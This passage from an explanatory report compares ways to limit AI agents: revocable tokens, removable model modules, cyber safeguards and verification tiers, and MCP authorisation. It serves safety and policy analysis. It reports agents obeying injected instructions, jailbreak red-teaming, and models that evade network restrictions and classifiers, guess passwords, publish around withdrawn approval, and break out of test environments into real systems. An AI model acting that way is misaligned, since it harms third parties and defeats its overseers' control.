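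Miller and colleagues think the myth comes partly from picturing capabilities as keys that anyone can copy. A forwarder has to be a resource that others use and also hold a reference of its own. In the key picture, doors don't hold keys, so nobody can build a forwarder, and the myth is true of copyable keys. Long chains of forwarders could slow a system down, but Miller and colleagues note that two capability-based operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, reduce the delay by storing the result of following a chain.

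The signed tokens in many agent systems can be copied, so an issuer that wants to withdraw one has to rely on the services that accept it to refuse it.

### Expiry, budgets and status checks

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, describe a trade-off between revocability and speed. A token that a service can validate without contacting anyone is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke. If the service instead queries a status checker on every call, the issuer can revoke the token at any moment, but each call takes longer. Subramanian and Sengupta consider this delay acceptable in most cases.

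In their example, a user plans a holiday through a coordinating agent, which has other agents book the flights and hotels. The user can stop all of them by revoking the coordinator's token, because each booking service checks the chain of grants back to the user and finds that one has been revoked.

| Method | When access ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | At a time set in advance | Nobody can end it sooner |
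| Use budget | After a set number of calls | Every one of those calls may be harmful |
| Revocation list | When each service receives the updated list | Calls succeed until then |
| Live status check | At the next call | Delay, and dependence on the checker |
| Caretaker | At the next request | All requests must go through the forwarder |

*VERA* (2026), which concerns revoking single links in a chain of delegation, gives a simple estimate of how many operations can still go through on withdrawn authority:

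stale operations = *v* × (token lifetime + propagation delay)

where *v* is the rate of operations. An agent that makes two database queries a second, with a 30-second token and a five-second delay in spreading the news, could make 70 more queries. Shortening the lifetime to five seconds would reduce this to 20, but the agent would need new tokens much more often. A use budget is better suited to rare, expensive actions. A token for one order leaves nothing to revoke once the agent has used it, though by then the order has gone through.

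Web browsers have faced this problem for decades. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and browsers could use a service called OCSP to ask the issuer whether a certificate was still valid. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since each query revealed to the issuer which site someone was visiting. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* describes how the industry, after a long struggle with revocation checking, avoided the problem by turning to short-lived certificates, some lasting only six days. A live check on agents' tokens could create a similar privacy problem if an outside company ran it, because the company would learn what the laboratory's agents were doing and when.

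A six-day expiry would be far too long for an agent that can place an order in seconds, so AgentCap combines a much shorter expiry with a use budget and a revocation check.

### When a revocation takes effect

A large system may have many gateways, each with its own stored copy of the permissions. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) separates a revocation into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a message about it, and gets an acknowledgement. The receiver stores the message. Then every gateway enforces the revocation, and no forbidden action gets through.

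The researchers tested what happens when the process stops after the fourth stage. Eight gateways got their updates from two receivers, and both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation. The researchers then blocked one receiver from passing it on to its four gateways. In every repetition, those gateways let through all 112 of the calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, even though the issuer's records showed a successful delivery. The researchers chose how to divide the calls, so the proportion doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment does show that a receiver's acknowledgement is not enough to declare a revocation complete. The issuer needs confirmation from each gateway and evidence that forbidden actions have stopped.

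A disconnected gateway can't receive a message revoking a permission. Setting expiry times on permissions helps, because the gateway can still check its own clock. The gateway could also refuse every call until it reconnects, but that would block legitimate work.

Even when a gateway has current information, an agent may pass its check and then lose approval before the action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with agents that fixed software bugs and published the results. The publishing service accepted all 12 publications whose approval had been withdrawn when it checked only that the software and its destination were unchanged, but none when it checked the approval in the same indivisible step as the publication. In 11 of 12 such refusals, the agents continued their work by publishing to a test system, for which they had separate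 permission.

Telling the model that a permission has been withdrawn is less reliable than checking the permission when the model acts. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the prompts stated the authorisation rule. Timely notices of the withdrawal prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by three of the five models, but fewer by the other two. Without a notice, all five mostly completed their tasks by taking unauthorised actions, even when they could have looked up the change. The check at the moment of action added less than a millisecond on average.

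### Ending one task without stopping another

Cancelling a task can leave parts of it running. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a worker program that serves two separately authorised tasks. Suppose the tasks are two laboratory projects, A and B, and project A has already queued an order and reserved the stock. The laboratory cancels project A and revokes its token, and the project's main program exits. The worker can still pick up the queued order and complete it. Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but would also stop project B.

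To end a project's authority, Zhu and Wang's protocol first prevents anyone from issuing new permissions under that project. It then places a barrier at every service that could still act for the project, and accounts for messages in transit between services. Work that another project also authorises may continue, but only after switching explicitly to that project's authorisation. The protocol reports that the authority has ended, that it hasn't, or that the outcome can't be determined, and it never counts a timeout as success.

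In tests of the protocol, all 17 scenarios had the expected outcome. A late action went through when the system only cancelled the task, but failed when the barrier was in place. However, the tests did not involve real outside services. The protocol depends on services that can install a barrier and report what they have already accepted, and a supplier with an ordinary web form could not do either.

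An owner can also tie permissions to a step within a task. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes Portico, which gives a coding agent temporary access to an extra file and withdraws it when an agreed event, such as passing tests, ends the step. The comparison system granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Portico rejected all ten later attempts to reuse the access, while the comparison system allowed all ten. Agents completed the same tasks under both systems, though the sample was small.

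### Withdrawing permissions as trust falls

These methods assume that somebody has decided to revoke. AgentCap can make the decision automatically using a trust score between 0 and 1. The score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% whenever the system refuses a request or the host software labels a completed call as anomalous. Three anomalies in a row give:

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
0.56 × 0.7 = 0.392
0.392 × 0.7 = 0.274

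With the default thresholds, the agent loses write access after the second anomaly, then loses all access and goes into a sandbox after the third. The laboratory's example policy requires a score of at least 0.5 to place an order, so the agent could correct one refused order but not a second.

An agent regains trust slowly, because each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between its current score and 1. An agent at 0.56 would need 79 normal outcomes in a row to get back to 0.8. This makes it hard for a compromised agent to hide its failures among routine calls, but an agent that makes an honest mistake recovers just as slowly. Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings, and the sandbox took effect after one to ten anomalies. Each trial included only one legitimate request, which always succeeded, so the results give little indication of how often a busy agent would be locked out.

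An attacker can also use the rule to cause disruption. If three papers contain injected instructions and the model follows each one, AgentCap can refuse all three orders and still lock out the laboratory's agent. That is much better than three misdirected shipments, but somebody has to notice the lockout and restore the agent's access.

### Withdrawing an ability from a hosted model

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer keeps control of it because users send requests to a service and never hold the weights. If the model has GRAM modules, the developer can turn off its virology ability in one deployment by setting a switch to 0. The change can take effect from the next request. It affects everyone using that deployment but no other deployments.

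Roland and colleagues also found that the switch can work as a dial. In their 800-million-parameter model, they replaced the switch for one module with a weight *t* between 0 and 1:

*h*(out) = core(*h*(in)) + *t* × module(*h*(in))

As *t* increased from 0 to 1, the model's performance on the module's subject rose steadily from its level with the module switched off to about that of an ordinary model. Performance on general text stayed the same. Low-rank adapters behaved similarly.

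Roland and colleagues suggest running a module at partial strength for deployments that need partial access to an ability. This is less precise than attenuating a permission, which can limit a token to one order instead of three. A module at half strength presumably gives a weaker version of everything it contains, including the vaccine knowledge and the hazardous knowledge. The experiment also measured only loss, so it does not identify a setting at which a dangerous task becomes impossible.

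A developer without suitable modules can replace the whole model. Bengio and colleagues note that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user, which is a considerable advantage if the flaw is serious. But replacement is less selective, because everyone moved to a model without virology knowledge loses access to that knowledge, including vaccine researchers. The developer could run both models and assign each user to one of them, but would need to have the second model ready.

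If no suitable model exists, the developer has to make one. This is likely to happen when a danger is unexpected, because a developer builds modules only for subjects it has already identified. Retraining on filtered data is the most thorough option and by far the slowest. Unlearning is quicker but tends to leave some of the knowledge in the model. Until a new model is ready, the developer can restrict who uses the old one or take it offline.

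### Weights that have left the developer's servers

Once someone else has a copy of the weights, the developer can no longer control which modules are turned on in that copy. Whoever has it can run it on their own computer, turn any module back on, and pass the copy to others. In this respect, model weights are like keys that can be copied, so the irrevocability myth is true of them. This applies whether the developer published the weights or someone stole them, though after a theft the developer may not know that a copy exists.

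Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can roll back every copy of a published model, and that its developer cannot make users install a corrected version. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer also loses any central point for observing how people use the model. Some developers embed a watermark in the model's output, or a fingerprint that links altered versions to the original. Both are harder to maintain in published models, and even a perfect fingerprint would identify a copy but not disable it. Developers can also watch for misuse of similar models on their own servers, which may reveal what people are doing with the downloaded ones.

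Developers therefore have to remove an ability before releasing the model. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could remove sensitive GRAM modules before publishing a model. They would have to delete the modules' weights, not just switch the modules off. The remaining model would also have to withstand fine-tuning by outsiders.

A developer who leaves the virology module out of a downloadable model can publish it later if the fears about it prove exaggerated, but cannot take it back once it is released. A laboratory that needs a downloadable model and might need virology later should therefore start without the module. Theft of a hosted model is harder to plan for, because the model usually keeps the modules its customers need. The developer could store sensitive modules separately from the core, so that a thief who copied one would not automatically get the other.

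### What nobody can take back

Revocation applies only to future use. Zhu and Wang's protocol accounts for actions that a service accepted before the barrier, but does not reverse them. If antibodies have already shipped to a stranger, the laboratory can try to cancel the order or recover the goods, but these are new actions that need their own permissions. Revoking all of the ordering agent's access at once could prevent it from cancelling the bad order, so the laboratory might want to withdraw the right to order before the right to cancel.

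Information is harder to recover than goods. What an agent has already read stays in the model's input until the laboratory starts a new session, and a new session wouldn't help if the agent had already sent the donor list to someone. Switching off a virology module also leaves earlier answers in the conversation, where the model can still read and use them.

Many agents also save notes for later sessions. An agent that wrote down a donor's name, or an attacker's delivery address, may read the note a week later under new permissions. Suresh and Gao leave tracking the origin of these notes to future work. Until software can do this, the laboratory would have to search the agent's notes after an incident and delete anything suspect.

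Knowledge can also survive in another model. A user with access to the virology module could save thousands of its answers and train a second model on them. The second model might be worse than the original, but switching off the module would not affect it.

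## What AI developers do in practice

The leading developers run their strongest models on their own servers, so they can restrict each user and request separately. They also choose what the models learn. Anthropic's recent Claude models are a useful case because the company has used both kinds of control for cybersecurity and has published detailed test results.

### Withholding training on cybersecurity

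In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at attacking software that the company gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public the same month. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, reports that Anthropic had tried during training to weaken Opus 4.7's cyber abilities more than its other abilities. The statement Bathgate quotes doesn't give the method or the size of the effect. Anthropic ranked Opus 4.7 below Mythos Preview in cyber ability, but they are different models, so the ranking can't show whether the attempt worked.

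According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic avoided training its next two Opus models on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 attributes that model's cyber skills to general ability rather than targeted training. Avoiding such training is a weaker measure than data filtering, because a model that never practises breaking into software still learns to read, write and debug large programs, and those skills are probably much of what it needs to find a security flaw.

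Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the tests for this comparison with its safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what users can get from them.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
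| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: complete exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 trials | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The OSS-Fuzz test covers about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. The model gets no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for crashing the program through a memory error and 1 for taking control of what the program runs next, which counts as a complete exploit. Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but turned far fewer of them into complete exploits. In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found and tries to build a working attack. Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%.

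The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 was smaller on other tests. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Opus 5 produced three quarters as many complete exploits as Mythos 5. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly defended networks. It completed the attack on one network in eight of ten attempts. On a better-protected network that no model has completed, its best attempt got one step further than any other model's, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The networks had no active defenders, and the model had access to them from the start.

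### What the Opus 5 result shows

The most informative comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, because Anthropic withheld cyber training from both. Complete Firefox exploits rose sixfold from the first model to the second, and complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic attributes the increase to greater general ability. If that is right, withholding targeted training slows the growth of an ability but doesn't stop it.

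The delay may also be short. CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that Mythos Preview averaged close to 10 on a 16-point exploit test. By late July, Opus 5, a model without cyber training, averaged 9.62 of 16 on ExploitBench in a single uninterrupted attempt, and 10.14 when the software prompted it to keep trying. On that measure, Opus 5 took about three months to catch up with a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

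Still, the pattern in OSS-Fuzz and Firefox is roughly what a developer would hope for. Finding a flaw resembles ordinary debugging, so general programming training should make a model better at it. Building an exploit requires steps programmers seldom take, such as arranging a program's memory so that a small error gives an attacker control. Withholding practice would then limit a model's ability to build exploits, which is more useful to attackers, more than its ability to find flaws, which defenders need.

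This explanation fits the figures, but other differences between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could account for some or all of the gap in exploitation. Mythos 5 shares its weights with Claude Fable 5, which costs twice as much to use as Opus 5 and which Anthropic considered its most capable generally available model at the time. A controlled experiment would instead train two copies of Opus 5 that differed only in whether they practised cyber tasks.

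Anthropic also did not fine-tune Opus 5 on exploitation before running these tests. Someone who stole the weights could do so, and a model that already finds flaws this well might quickly learn to exploit them.

### Filtering before an open release

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to their model card, OpenAI removed harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o.

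OpenAI's researchers then fine-tuned the larger model to make it as good as they could at biology and cybersecurity tasks, as an attacker might. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. This is the right kind of test for an open release, but a comparison with o3 can't show how much of the shortfall filtering caused, because the models differ in many other ways.

Anthropic relies heavily on external controls to limit biological misuse of its hosted models. As a precaution, it treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. The protections it lists all leave the model's knowledge intact: classifiers that run during each conversation, controlled exemptions from those classifiers, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, rapid responses to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.

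### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic explained at the launch that they are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

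Fable's cyber safeguard works in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The results from the probe and the classifier together determine whether the request is blocked. A weaker model answers blocked requests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5.

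Sending a request to the weaker model, Opus 4.8, limits the answer, because clever wording can't make it write an exploit beyond its ability. But this limit applies only to requests the safeguard catches, and any it misses go to a model with all of Mythos's abilities. Opus 4.8 also needs safeguards of its own. CyberScoop reports that it could reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws in a set of open-source projects from a description of each, and that its safeguards reduced this to 1%.

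Anthropic had outside testers attack similar safeguards on Opus 5. Trajectory Labs completed one harmful task in about 100 hours, using prompts specific to that task. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours. An automated attacker from Gray Swan also completed none, after 150 attempts at each task. None of them found a technique that worked across many tasks, but Anthropic says it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

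Blocking individual requests also stops some legitimate work. The Hacker News (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a switch to the weaker model, a figure that includes correctly blocked requests. The burden is heavier for security teams, whose ordinary work looks suspicious. Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, complained in Fortune (2026) that "analyzing an attack looks a lot like preparing one" and that a team handling an incident can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code.

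Anthropic has since narrowed what it blocks. Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code for any user, but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source. Anthropic expected this and other changes to make the safeguards intervene about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as robust. The distinction between source code and compiled programs is sensible, but it is a guess about the user's purpose, since a hospital that wants to check a medical device may not have the manufacturer's source code either.

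### Fewer restrictions for verified users

Anthropic concedes that the content of a request is often not enough to determine whether it is legitimate. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, do much the same things as criminals. According to Anthropic's account of its Fable safeguards, the difference is who is doing the work and what authorisation they have.

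The company therefore verifies some users. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes who can join each tier:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis and similar work | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
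| Red Team | Also authorised penetration testing | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Testing of safety-critical systems, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government |

According to the Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), members of the program must let Anthropic retain their data, and by 15 December 2026 those in the Defense tier must also switch to phishing-resistant sign-in and stop using API keys. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, so removing it ties access more closely to the verified person.

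In February 2026, OpenAI began a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified individuals and companies easier access to its models for defensive work. Both schemes relax restrictions based on the user's identity. OpenAI could also control how much computation a model uses, since performance doesn't depend on the weights alone. Its system card for GPT-5.5 describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same model using additional computation in parallel, and OpenAI tests the Pro version separately where the extra computation might change the risk.

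These arrangements restrict access by request and by identity. They leave the abilities in place, since every Fable user's request goes to a model that has them. They also differ from object capabilities. An object capability for penetration testing would apply to one network, permit particular kinds of test, and expire with the contract. A tier covers a kind of work, but only a network's owner can authorise an attack on that network.

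A verified account therefore has something like ambient authority. Suppose a penetration tester's agent reads a web page containing an injected instruction to attack a different company. Because the request comes from an account in the Red Team tier, a safeguard that would stop the same request from an ordinary user may let it through. Whoever wrote the instruction would then be using the tester's access, much as in the example of the vaccine laboratory's public inbox.

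Identity checks make access easy to withdraw, though not always selectively. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June because the Trump administration was concerned about foreign nationals using them. Anthropic later restored both models, but while they were offline, users who had raised no concern lost access too.

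### Giving users a result instead of the model

Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws, comes closer to a narrow grant of access. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a customer selects a collection of source code for Mythos 5 to scan. The customer receives a list of flaws, with a severity rating and a suggested fix for each, but can't send Mythos 5 a prompt. To apply a fix, the customer uses whichever Claude models they already have access to, and a person must approve every change.

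In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the customer has no permission to use Mythos directly but has authority to obtain one kind of result from it. This access is much narrower than an account in the verification programme, so Anthropic can offer the scans to business customers it hasn't verified for cyber work. Anthropic is also helping other security companies build similar products that each run Mythos for a defined task and return only that task's output.

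The restriction is in the interface, so Mythos can still write exploits. Source code can contain injected instructions, and if the model followed them during a scan, it might return something other than a list of flaws. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its task. The list of flaws can also be dangerous by itself. Anthropic intends customers to scan code they own, but anyone can copy open-source code, and a list of its unfixed flaws would be as useful to an attacker as to its maintainers.

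### Permissions for agents

Developers of agents also need to control what a model can do on a customer's computer. In 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users to approve file edits and most commands that could change something, unless users had written rules to allow or forbid those actions. Repeated requests encourage people to approve without reading. In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach, and reported that the sandbox reduced approval requests by 84% in internal use. The sandbox is an external restriction because the operating system enforces it whatever commands the model issues.

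During Anthropic's internal use, Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers to finish a user's task. These attempts, together with rarer attempts to get into a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. In one case, an unfinished version of the model was logged out of a service and tried to log back in by guessing common passwords, a method that can't work if access depends on an object reference instead of a password.

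With Opus 5, Anthropic also let developers change an agent's tools during a conversation without losing the stored processing that makes long conversations cheaper. A laboratory could use this to remove the ordering tool before its agent opens a paper. That would follow Meta's Rule of Two more closely than leaving every tool available throughout, but the developer still has to decide when to remove it.

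### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A *server* offers tools, such as a database search, and the agent's software connects to it as a *client*. Authorisation is optional in the protocol's November 2025 specification. For servers that clients connect to over the web, authorisation is based on OAuth 2.1, a common standard. The user signs in and approves access, and the client receives a token to send with its requests.

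A client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token issued for a different one. The server must not pass the client's token on to another service, so it needs a separate token to call the laboratory's supplier, for example. These rules address a version of Hardy's confused deputy problem. Tokens can also carry *scopes*, which are named groups of permitted actions, and a server can ask for a further scope when a task needs it.

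The specification is much less specific about individual tool calls. A scope might allow the laboratory's agent to place orders, but the protocol has no standard way to limit that scope to one delivery address or to require that the address came from the staff rather than from a paper. The specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, and recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call. Server and agent developers have to work out the rest. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but clients must not rely on these labels unless they trust the server.

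Servers that run on the user's own computer have even looser access controls. Under the specification, they take their credentials from the surrounding system instead of using OAuth, so an agent may get whatever access those credentials give. A laboratory that connects its agent through the protocol would therefore still need something like AgentCap or IntentCap to check individual orders, or an ordering tool with the address built in.

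## Which threats each approach leaves open

An ordering tool with the delivery address built in would prevent text in a paper from causing the agent to redirect the laboratory's supplies, but it wouldn't stop the agent from telling a user how to grow a hazardous bacterium. Removing that knowledge from the weights would make the agent less able to answer the user, but it wouldn't protect the deliveries. The table compares the two approaches on these threats and five others.

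| Threat | Weight-level scoping | External restriction | What remains with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user seeking dangerous advice | Stops it if the ability is really gone | Limits who may ask and what the agent may read | Knowledge the user supplies |
| Prompt injection | Stops only harms that need a removed ability | Stops actions the policy forbids | Harmful actions the policy allows |
| Stolen or released weights | Protects as far as removal survives fine-tuning | None once someone has a copy | Relearning, and any parts left in the copy |
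| Fine-tuning by a customer | Resists small amounts | Still works if the customer can't change the checks | Advice based on restored knowledge |
| A wrong or over-broad policy | Limits harms that need a removed ability | Fails | Harm that needs only ordinary abilities |
| A flaw in the enforcement layer | May make the flaw harder to find or use | Fails | Flaws that take little skill to use |
| A model pursuing aims of its own | Narrows what it can do | Narrows what it can reach, whatever it intends | Harm through permitted actions |

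### Dangerous advice and injected instructions

Limiting a model's abilities in its weights stops a user from getting dangerous advice only if the developer has removed the relevant ability instead of suppressing it, and if the user can't paste the missing material into the prompt. External restrictions can control who uses the agent and which papers it opens, but they don't stop an approved user from getting information already in the model's weights.

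Prompt injection usually causes harm through ordinary abilities. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that had a few basic tools, such as reading files and running commands. Each of four scenarios was run ten times without protections. The agent followed instructions hidden in a code repository in 90% of runs. In the two scenarios where it ran untrusted commands or scripts with access to secret keys, it behaved unsafely every time. The test was small, and Goel designed the scenarios to illustrate these problems. Still, removing dangerous subjects from the weights would have made little difference, because no plausible list of such subjects would include reading a file.

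A check outside the model can stop such actions if its policy covers them and it can identify which text is untrusted. AgentCap's tests showed that an attacker can still succeed through an unprotected value. An attacker can also aim for harmful text instead of a harmful action. If a paper contained a hidden instruction to add a hazardous protocol to the agent's summary, a strict purchasing service would not stop the agent from complying, but a model without knowledge of the protocol could not comply unless the paper also supplied it.

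### Copied and retrained models

The checks around an agent are separate from the model's weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them. Against this threat, external controls can only make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes measures of this kind, including giving fewer people and programs standing access to systems that hold weights and blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default.

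Once a copy of a model leaves the developer's control, protection depends on what the copy contains. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a design in which the developer always holds two versions of a model, a full one for authorised users and a public one without the removable parts. A thief who copies the full version gets the working hazardous ability. Data filtering protects against both release and theft, as long as the developer never trains a version that has the hazardous knowledge.

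A customer can also retrain a model without holding its weights, by using the developer's fine-tuning service. This could accidentally restore a removed ability, for example if a vaccine laboratory trained the model on its own papers. GRAM withstood a fine-tuning test by Roland and colleagues, but the test used only as much text as perhaps 50 scientific papers, and many laboratories have far more. The developer can screen the customer's training text, but this is another external check, and it works only if it recognises the removed subject.

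Retraining doesn't weaken a tool boundary in the same way. Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker may control what the model proposes. Even if a customer trained the model to obey every instruction it read, the model would not get a token for an address that appeared only in an untrusted paper. This holds only if the customer can't rewrite the policy, but a laboratory that runs its own agent usually can.

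### Mistakes in the policy or its enforcement

Suresh and Gao describe AgentCap's guarantee as deterministic because a call reaches a tool only if it satisfies the configured policy. If the policy is too broad, AgentCap will consistently allow calls it should block. Agents also tend to use excess permissions. In one of Goel's scenarios, the task required only reading and writing files, but the agent used a general command line in 40% of runs.

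A policy can also allow more than it appears to. Goel describes an agent that runs in a sandbox but can start a company's automated build process, which tests and deploys software using production passwords. The agent has no permission to use those passwords, but it has authority to cause a deployment, which someone who reviewed only the sandbox would miss.

Weight-level scoping can limit the damage from such mistakes, but only where the harm requires a removed ability. Wrong labels in the training data are its equivalent of a wrong policy. Hazardous knowledge stays in the model if the labels cover too little. The model also loses useful abilities if the labels cover too much or if related subjects share knowledge. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions on a broad exam but accounted for 57% to 75% of the total score loss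 after the removal of hazardous biology.

Mistakes in an access policy are easier to fix than mistakes in training labels. A laboratory can correct a list of approved addresses in minutes, whereas correcting a label may require a new model. However, training can compensate for some missing labels. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish mostly ended up in the removable part of their model. An access policy cannot compensate for a missing rule, so if the laboratory forgets to write an address check, the policy does not restrict which addresses the model can reach.

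Even a correct policy depends on the software that enforces it. Suresh and Gao trust AgentCap's policy engine, wrapper, gateway, signing keys and connections, and they assume that nobody can forge a signature or bypass the tool interface. A serious flaw in any of these parts could let an unauthorised call through. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed this type of failure in a different system, where several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment and had then reached Hugging Face's systems.

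### Tests that reached real systems

That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found a simpler failure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. The tests gave a model a fictional target and asked it to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

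In each case, a model that couldn't complete the exercise as set, or was looking for another way to complete it, ended up acting on real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database and took data, which Anthropic described in July as the most serious impact. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

In these incidents, external restriction failed because it was misconfigured. The boundary around the test was open, so the models didn't need to defeat it. No one noticed at the time. Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs afterwards, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not detected the activity. The review also missed some transcripts, so the fourth incident came to light later. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents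 of similar or greater severity.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had reason to think everything they encountered was part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and no attempt to evade oversight or coordinate with other agents.

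The later assessment is more convincing because Anthropic tested the earlier explanation instead of relying on what the models had written about their beliefs. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw pieces of evidence from the incident one at a time, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic also acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The models ran without the usual cyber safeguards because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, monitor runs as they happen, and state the limits of the exercise in the prompt.

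Telling a model its limits helps, but it is a poor substitute for enforcing them with controls such as a working network block, which doesn't weaken as the conversation goes on. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

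Sealing the environment would not have prevented a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. In that incident too, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, but the testers had deliberately given it access. The boundary worked as configured, but the permission was too broad given how the model behaved.

### A model with aims of its own

The incidents provide little evidence about a model that deliberately works against its operators. Such a model might search for gaps in its restrictions instead of coming across them during a task. It might also behave well whenever it recognised a test, a possibility Anthropic raises about future models, so a clean test record would be weaker evidence that an ability had been removed.

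In the closest experiment, Anthropic produced a score-seeking model by training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident. The model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The attack was deliberately easy, so the difference reflects willingness more than skill. If training goes wrong in this way, the developer has to rely on restrictions that work without the model's cooperation.

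In principle, a tool boundary works regardless of the model's aims, because it applies the same rule to a helpful agent and a hostile one. This holds only if the model can't alter or avoid the checks, and if no combination of permitted actions can cause the harm the boundary is meant to prevent. Removing an ability also works regardless of the model's aims, provided the model can't regain it. Neither approach stops a model from misusing what it needs for its job. For example, the laboratory's reading agent could leave an important result out of a summary without exceeding any permission or using any specialised knowledge.

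### The laboratory agent under four designs

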